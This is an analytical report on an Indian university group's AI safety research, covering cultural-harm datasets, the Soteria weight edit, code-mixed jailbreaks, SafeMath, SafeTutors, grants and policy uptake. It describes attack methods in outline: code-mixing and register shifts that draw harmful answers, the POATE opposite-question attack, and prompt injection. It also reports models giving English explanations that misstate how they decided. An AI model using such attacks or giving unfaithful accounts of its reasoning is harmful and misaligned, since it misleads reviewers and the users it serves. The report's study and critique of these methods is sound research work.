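### Language as a stand-in for culture

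The 11 cultures are language groups, which are a crude way to divide people. "Arabic culture" covers 22 countries, although the paper's own list of Arab sensitivities includes the mistake of treating the Arab world as a single culture. "Bengali culture" combines Hindus and Muslims in India and Bangladesh. Some of the questions filed under Hindi are about Hindus, which confuses a language with a religion.

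Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) make the general objection that alignment research usually reduces culture to fixed demographic categories or superficial facts. They want researchers to add interpretive social science methods modelled on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which explains behaviour through its meaning to the people involved. In the Kaleidoscope paper, Banerjee and colleagues defend their use of language as no more than a proxy for cultural variation, and rely on the lists of sensitive subjects to add local detail. In the Soteria paper, Banerjee and colleagues concede that their method cannot cover every cultural nuance.

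The proxy is good enough for openly prejudiced questions, which make up most of the test set. For example, a model that accepts the premise of a question about how Bengalis exploit the poor has failed, whichever Bengalis the question refers to. The dataset is much less suited to deciding what would offend "Hindi culture" when Hindi speakers disagree with one another, because a majority vote among seven students hides such disagreement.

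### Soteria

Soteria is the group's method for making a model safer in a particular language by changing about 3% of its weights. It combines the harm vector from Safety Arithmetic with a search for the attention heads that matter most in that language.

The search uses five simple tasks translated into the language, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite. Each prompt contains several worked examples followed by a new question. The team first runs correct prompts through the model and records each head's average output. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the model less likely to get the new question right. Finally, they put one head's recorded output back and measure how far the right answer recovers:

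effect of a head = P(right answer, shuffled prompt, head restored) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

In an invented example, the right answer has a probability of 0.10 after shuffling. Restoring one head raises it to 0.16, an effect of 0.06, and restoring another raises it to 0.11, an effect of 0.01, so the first head ranks higher. The team averages each head's effect over all the tasks and keeps the top half of the heads.

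As in Safety Arithmetic, the harm vector is the change that harmful training makes to the weights. The team sets it to zero everywhere except in the weights that carry the chosen heads' output to the rest of the network, multiplies it by a strength λ, and subtracts the result from the model. An eight-billion-weight Llama has 1,024 heads, each with 128 × 4,096 output weights. Half of the heads therefore have about 268 million output weights, or just over 3% of the model.

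The abstract describes these heads as the ones "most responsible for harmful content generation", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. The search measures how much a head helps with ordinary tasks in a language and does not involve harmful answers.

The team tested Soteria in twelve languages on existing datasets and on a new one, XThreatBench, which has 3,000 harmful prompts based on Meta's content rules. Each language has 250 prompts, with 25 in each of ten categories, such as fraud, hate speech and privacy violations. A change of two percentage points in one language therefore represents only five answers.

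The paper's fullest table covers SoteriaU, a variant that makes one change for all languages, using heads that rank highly in at least three quarters of them. The figures below are averages of that table's results, in per cent, before and after the change. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, are English, Chinese, Spanish, French and German. The mid-resource languages are Hindi, Arabic, Thai and Bulgarian, and the low-resource languages are Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. MultiJail is an older set of harmful requests.

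| Model and test | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MultiJail | 42 → 19 | 44 → 25 | 39 → 23 |
| Qwen 2, MultiJail | 23 → 11 | 22 → 12 | 30 → 24 |
| Mistral, MultiJail | 30 → 16 | 29 → 23 | 12 → 3 |
| Phi 3.5, MultiJail | 20 → 4 | 24 → 18 | 22 → 19 |
| Llama 3.1, XThreatBench | 21 → 13 | 25 → 19 | 20 → 16 |
| Qwen 2, XThreatBench | 12 → 7 | 15 → 13 | 18 → 16 |
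| Mistral, XThreatBench | 20 → 12 | 28 → 20 | 12 → 3 |
| Phi 3.5, XThreatBench | 10 → 7 | 12 → 15 | 12 → 14 |

SoteriaU helped in most cases, but on MultiJail its proportional benefit was smallest in the low-resource languages for every model except Mistral. On XThreatBench it made Phi worse in five languages, including Bengali and Telugu. Results also varied widely among languages in the same group. On MultiJail, Llama's rate fell from 52% to 22% in Tamil but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali.

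The low-resource languages were not consistently the most dangerous at the start. The paper's text gives their starting rates on MultiJail as often above 60%, but the highest in the table is 52%, and Mistral's starting rate in Telugu was 5%. A model may fail to give a harmful answer in Telugu because it writes the language poorly, not because it is safe. In the April talk *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, Mukherjee (2025) described a fall from about 60% to around 10% across languages, whereas in the table Llama's average on MultiJail falls from about 42% to 22%.

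Choosing heads separately for each language seems to add little. On XSafety, another multilingual test set, Llama's average rate fell from 11.8% to 5.5% with language-specific heads and to 6.9% with shared ones. Language-specific heads were also slightly better for Mistral and Phi, but slightly worse for Qwen.

Soteria worked fairly well against two published attacks on Llama 3.1, one of which Hazra helped to develop. That attack's success rate on MultiJail fell from 62% to 36% in the low-resource languages. General ability, measured by MMLU, barely changed. The paper reports no over-refusal test, though, so some of the gain could come from refusing harmless requests. GPT-4o was the only judge, with no human check in any of the twelve languages. The team also left out answers that GPT-4o's content filter stopped it from labelling, and these may have been among the most harmful.

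### Mixed languages

Testing each language separately misses code-mixing, which is common in India. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, turned questions from the Kaleidoscope dataset into code-mixed ones. Three small open models gave harmful answers much more often to the code-mixed versions than to the English originals.

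The team then estimated how much each word in a question influenced the answer. When a model was safe in English but harmful in the mixed version, the words that signalled harm tended to lose influence. This could mean that the model failed to detect the danger, but it could also reflect poorer understanding in general. The mixed sentences were artificial, and GPT-4o was again the only judge, so the size of the effect in real conversations is uncertain.

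### Explanations in English

Companies that serve people in many languages often want their systems to report in English. A support team might receive a Hindi complaint that money has left an account but has not reached the recipient, along with a model's fluent English summary that describes the transaction as "failed", which is a different problem.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of a model's explanation affects how well the explanation reflects the model's decision. They ran Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts, and classifying hate speech from the HateXplain dataset. Each model had to give a label, copy the input words that served as evidence, and write an explanation in either the input language or English.

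The main measure, comprehensiveness, is the share of cases in which hiding the words the model cited as evidence changes the label. If the label stays the same, the model did not need those words. Sufficiency here is the share of cases in which the cited words alone produce the same label, so higher is better, unlike in the HateXplain paper.

In one Hindi example, it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The model was tested on whether it follows that she used the umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation cited both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding them changed the model's answer. Its English explanation cited only the rain, and hiding that did not change the answer.

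Asking for English lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and 19 of the drops were statistically significant. Accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point, so the models understood the input about equally well. The largest drop was for Qwen checking facts in Hindi, where comprehensiveness fell by a factor of 5.7, from 0.579 to 0.101. The median drop was about nine percentage points, and Llama's drop on the same Hindi task was only five.

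Sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations, although shorter evidence should have lowered it. Shorter evidence could still explain the lower comprehensiveness, because hiding fewer words is less likely to change a label. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the English setting leads models to cite words that make a tidy justification, even when the decision rests on something else. The cited words also matched human choices more often in 12 of the 16 comparisons on the first two tasks, so a reviewer might find the less faithful explanation more convincing.

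For hate speech, the team argues that English explanations lose slang and cultural cues, and so do worse on both counts. But the match with human choices rose in four of the eight comparisons and fell in the other four. The test is also a poor guide to Indian hate speech, because the Hindi and Bengali posts are machine translations of English posts from Twitter and Gab, and may have lost some cues. The team's practical advice, which doesn't depend on this result, is to check explanations in the language of the input and to treat an English version as a summary for the reader instead of a record of how the model decided.

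## The group's people, teaching and influence in India, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 the people behind the safety papers had spread well beyond Mukherjee's department. Rima Hazra worked in Singapore after Kharagpur and is now an assistant professor at TCG CREST, a private research institute in Kolkata, according to TCG CREST's *Rima Hazra*. *SafeMath* (Basu, Mitra and colleagues, March 2026) lists her at the National University of Singapore, while *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, March 2026) lists Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands alongside TCG CREST. The dates of these moves are uncertain because researchers sometimes hold two posts or keep an old affiliation on a paper.

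Somnath Banerjee did a doctorate under Mukherjee while working as a technical leader at Cisco, the networking company, according to Banerjee's home page. Banerjee previously worked at Fujitsu, Cognizant and IBM India. The home page's *News* section lists seven paper acceptances between September 2024 and November 2025, a high rate for someone with a full-time job elsewhere. Hazra also contributed to this work. TCG CREST credits Hazra with mentoring two Kharagpur doctoral students, one of whom submitted a thesis with the same title as Banerjee's.

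Sayan Layek, a Kharagpur student, is less visible but co-wrote most of the safety papers, including SafeInfer, Soteria, SafeTutors, the Cultural Kaleidoscope paper and both 2024 papers on editing and repairing models.

Author lists show how much Mukherjee's role varies. In computer science, the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology papers, lists 11 publications from 2024 to 2026 on its page for Rima Hazra. Mukherjee is last author of six, including SafeMath and the Cultural Kaleidoscope paper. On a seventh, Soteria, Mukherjee is next to last and Hazra last, as on SafeInfer, which suggests that Hazra had at least an equal share in directing both. Mukherjee is not listed on the other four: the two 2024 papers with Soujanya Poria, a paper on an attack called POATE, and SafeTutors.

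### The talk, the tutorial and the course

In April 2025 Mukherjee presented the group's safety work in a short talk for FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety. The talk covered TechHazardQA, SafeInfer, cultural harm and Soteria, which all deal with models writing harmful replies to people's requests. He did not discuss loss of control, in which AI systems deceive their developers, resist correction or pursue goals of their own.

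Mukherjee also said the weakness to requests for code or pseudocode is common across models, though the group's clearest evidence of the weakness comes from Llama-2.

In the talk, Mukherjee clearly favoured light fixes. He called SafeInfer a "simple technique" and introduced the work on culture as a search for "some very simple solutions". A university laboratory has the resources for such fixes, but they reduce harmful answers without eliminating them. That reduction is useful for insults or fraud, where every prevented answer is a gain, but it would be much less reassuring for loss of control, where a single failure could do great harm.

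*Beyond Guardrails* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2025) describes the group's half-day tutorial for a conference in Mumbai in December 2025, aimed at engineers and researchers with basic knowledge of language technology. The tutorial included prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and harmful requests made through lettering or icons in an image. It also included the risks of agents, which are models that operate other software. The presenters built the session around their own papers.

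In spring 2026 Mukherjee and Pawan Goyal taught a course on AI safety at Kharagpur, with three hours of classes a week, two programming assignments and two exams. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists 17 topics. At least five are techniques from the group's papers: model editing, task vectors, alignment during generation, model merging, and activation patching (which Soteria uses to rank attention heads). Other topics include jailbreaks, machine unlearning (making a model forget chosen material), watermarking and training on human preferences.

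The syllabus also covers scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and superalignment, which means aligning systems far more capable than people. Both bear directly on loss of control. That subject was therefore probably missing from a short talk about four papers because of what the group has researched, not because the group sees it as outside AI safety.

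### Grants

TCG CREST lists a 2024 Microsoft grant of about 1.5 million rupees, held by Hazra and Mukherjee, as one of only five awarded to proposals from India. It also lists a joint 2025 grant of about 10 million rupees from the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), a government funder. Banerjee dates the ANRF grant to December 2025 and names Mukherjee as a collaborator. That grant is nearly four times the budget of Mukherjee's government project on online hate. These details come from the recipients or their employer.

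The ANRF project, "Subtle Logic, Serious Risk", has the largest grant on record for the group's safety research. It is about attacks that exploit a model's reasoning, and it continues a line of work that began without Mukherjee, when Hazra worked on the POATE attack with Rachneet Singh Sachdeva and Iryna Gurevych. POATE starts from a question that means the opposite of the harmful one, then uses the contrast to lead the model to the harmful answer. It succeeded 44% of the time across six families of models.

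### Arithmetic with harmful stories

Two of the newest papers are about education. A child may copy a word problem from a worksheet into a chatbot, and the chatbot may repeat whatever story the problem contains. Basu and colleagues point to studies of gender stereotypes in textbooks and to reports of school exercises that involve counting casualties.

To test this, they built ToxicGSM from GSM8K, a standard set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems. They took about 4,000 problems that need two or three steps and used a language model without safety training to add a harmful theme to each, keeping the numbers the same. In an invented and fairly mild example, a problem about four friends sharing 16 apples might become one about four thieves sharing 16 stolen phones. The nine themes, mostly from the SafeInfer paper, include bomb making, fraud and child abuse. The team then kept the roughly 1,920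 problems that Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for mathematics, could solve, and had people check them. This filtering makes the set easier, so accuracy on ToxicGSM is a poor measure of how much a harmful story interferes with arithmetic.

SafeMath, the repair, extends the activation shift from Safety Arithmetic. To the safety direction, Basu and colleagues add a second one, which they compute from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They made the incorrect solutions by swapping operations, such as subtraction for addition. As the model writes, the method adds both directions to each activation h:

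h′ = h + α × v(mathematics) + β × v(safety)

It then rescales the result, as Safety Arithmetic does. The table shows the percentage of ToxicGSM problems that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No change | Instruction to answer safely | Safety Arithmetic | SafeMath, safety direction only | SafeMath, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaMath (8 billion weights) | 84.9 | 86.4 | 64.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
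| LlamaMath (70 billion) | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| DeepSeekMath | 86.9 | 87.8 | 50.5 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2-Math | 78.2 | 70.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3 | 77.7 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 |

Using both directions raised accuracy in every model, by 3.7 points on average. The larger LlamaMath model improved the most, but telling it to answer safely worked almost as well. The team tried four values each of α and β and reported the best combination. The main text doesn't mention a separate set of problems for this tuning, so a gain of one or two points could partly be luck.

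Safety Arithmetic had reduced general ability only slightly in the 2024 tests, but here it lowered accuracy by 21 points in the smaller LlamaMath, 36 in DeepSeekMath and 45 in Qwen3. Basu and colleagues applied only its activation shift, not its change to the weights. The strength of the shift may explain much of the drop. For three of the five models, SafeMath's safety direction alone worked best at a strength of 0.01, compared with the 0.12 the 2024 team used.

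The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Six undergraduates judged the smaller LlamaMath's answers to 200 problems, with and without SafeMath. By majority vote, 40.5% of the answers were safe without it and 50% with it, a gain of only 19 answers that still left half unsafe. Basu and colleagues call the rise substantial because the annotators agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but close agreement shows that the labels are consistent, not that the improvement is large.

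### Tutors that give too much away

In SafeTutors, Hazra and colleagues define tutor safety much more broadly. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. By their definition, a safe tutor has the student substitute 2 and check, while an unsafe one writes out the full solution and gives x = 5. The unsafe answer is correct and polite, but it leaves the student nothing to work out.

The team divided such failures into 11 kinds of harm and 48 narrower risks, including reliance on the tutor's approval, handing over whole assignments and emotional attachment. They generated 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations from about 500 problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry, then tested ten open models and one closed model. Every model had a harm rate above 60% on at least five of the 11 kinds of harm with single questions, and on at least six in conversations.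 Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family did better than smaller ones on some kinds of harm and worse on others.

Pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% with single questions to 77.8% in conversations of several turns. These figures seem to cover only one of the 11 kinds of harm, problems in the relationship between student and tutor, including excessive trust and dependence. Average harm across all kinds rose by 6 to 11 points, depending on the subject. The team wrote the conversations with a red-teaming technique in which the simulated student pushes harder at each turn, so the rise reflects this pressure as well as the length of the conversations.

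Whether any of this work belongs to AI safety is debatable. Hazra and colleagues cite older research in which students who exploited the system to get hints and answers learned less. A critic could reply that a tutor who gives away answers is ineffective rather than dangerous. The benchmark does not settle the matter because it scores the models' replies and does not measure student learning.

*AURA* (2025), which Banerjee lists as accepted for the 2026 AAAI conference, returns to harmful answers in general. Its method is meant to make models consider the uses an object permits (its affordances), such as standing on a chair, and the risks of those uses. It scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, has the model criticise its own reasoning, and steers generation towards safer steps. The paper reports better results than methods that score only the outcome.

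### Use by other researchers

Outside researchers have used the group's hate speech datasets, including HateXplain and MACD. Use of its safety datasets is much harder to find, and most of the recorded reuse is by the group itself. Basu and colleagues adopted SafeInfer's harm categories and used Safety Arithmetic as a comparison, and the code-mixing study reused the Cultural Kaleidoscope questions.

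Three 2026 papers on the safety of language models in South Asian languages do not cite the group. They are a reasonable test of its influence because their authors had good reason to look for earlier work of this kind.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is the closest in subject. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health, had native speakers translate them into 12 languages, and tested ten models on the resulting 6,000 prompts. A model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is strict, because a different label in one language breaks the agreement and a refusal counts as different from a safe answer. Of the prompts with a harmful label in English, 63.3% kept it in most languages.

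Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compare IndicSafe with four other datasets but not with XThreatBench, the Soteria paper's test set, which covers four of the same languages. Both work at Oracle America, so IndicSafe is more a study about India than one from an Indian laboratory.

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) at L3Cube Labs in Pune, India, trained a small model to label requests and replies as safe or unsafe in ten Indian languages and English. The model runs beside a chatbot as a filter, whereas the Kharagpur methods alter the chatbot itself. The team started by translating Nemotron, an existing safety dataset, with Google Translate. Their model's F1 score was about 0.88, compared with about 0.82 for CultureGuard, the earlier filter on which they built.

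Bramhecha and colleagues also report no false alarms on the harmless questions in XSTest, the over-refusal test that the Kharagpur group uses. Their percentages are possible only if just one of the 450 prompts was counted as harmless, but XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. The result is therefore not evidence that IndicGuard avoids over-refusal.

The third paper, *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), is from researchers in Bangladesh and the United States. They wrote 879 prompts about crimes and abuses in Bangladesh and tested 18 models. Requests in the style of a Bengali newspaper investigation drew at least partly harmful answers 63.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% for direct requests in English. Casual messages that mixed Bengali and English had the lowest rate, at 45.8%. Banerjee and colleagues, from Mukherjee's group, had found that code-mixing made three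 small models more likely to give harmful answers. The two results can both be right, because the casual messages also read as pleas for help from a friend, which may have affected the models. But code-mixing does not seem to weaken safeguards in every setting.

At IIIT Hyderabad, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru's students have studied AI agents in more depth than the Kharagpur group has in its papers. IIIT Hyderabad's *Kavathekar Ishan Kishorkumar* summarises a June 2026 master's thesis that includes TAMAS, a test of six types of attack on systems in which several AI agents work together. The thesis also introduces a dataset for detecting machine-written news in Hindi. The summary doesn't mention any work from Kharagpur, but such a short summary would rarely name other groups' work.

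Three reference lists are a small sample, so researchers at IIT Delhi, IIT Madras or Microsoft Research India may still have used the group's data. Microsoft's grant and the papers its staff co-wrote with the group do not count as independent use.

### Government

Banerjee reports that the organisers of a government-backed research showcase at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi selected six of the group's papers. The same home page lists the nominations of SafeInfer, Soteria and the Cultural Kaleidoscope paper to represent India at ACM ARCS 2026, a computing research event. It also lists an invitation to speak on responsible AI in psychiatry at NIMHANS, the national mental health institute. These honours suggest that the papers are well regarded, but they do not show that any official, company or hospital has used the methods.

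An AI safety institute, a public body that tests models for risks, would be the most obvious official user. India's government announced one in early 2025 but does not appear to have formally established it by October 2026. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports remarks by Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. Shrivastava said that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were in place and that more would follow once the institute was formally constituted. The article does not name the projects. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) also treated the institute as something India still lacked.

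Indian AI policy is also running late. The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said on 8 October that a consultation paper on AI would appear within a month. It was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), and the IT ministry cited developments in advanced models. The lack of official uptake of the group's work may therefore reflect the slow growth of Indian institutions as much as the work's merits.

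Business Standard also quotes Mayank Vatsa, an AI professor at IIT Jodhpur, as saying India has yet to produce "a single AI safety benchmark". Taken literally, this is wrong, since TechHazardQA, HarmEval and XThreatBench are AI safety benchmarks from Kharagpur and its collaborators. Vatsa added that no models use benchmarks that India has developed independently. That claim is about adoption and is harder to rebut. His omission of the Kharagpur datasets suggests that they are not well known, even among Indian specialists.
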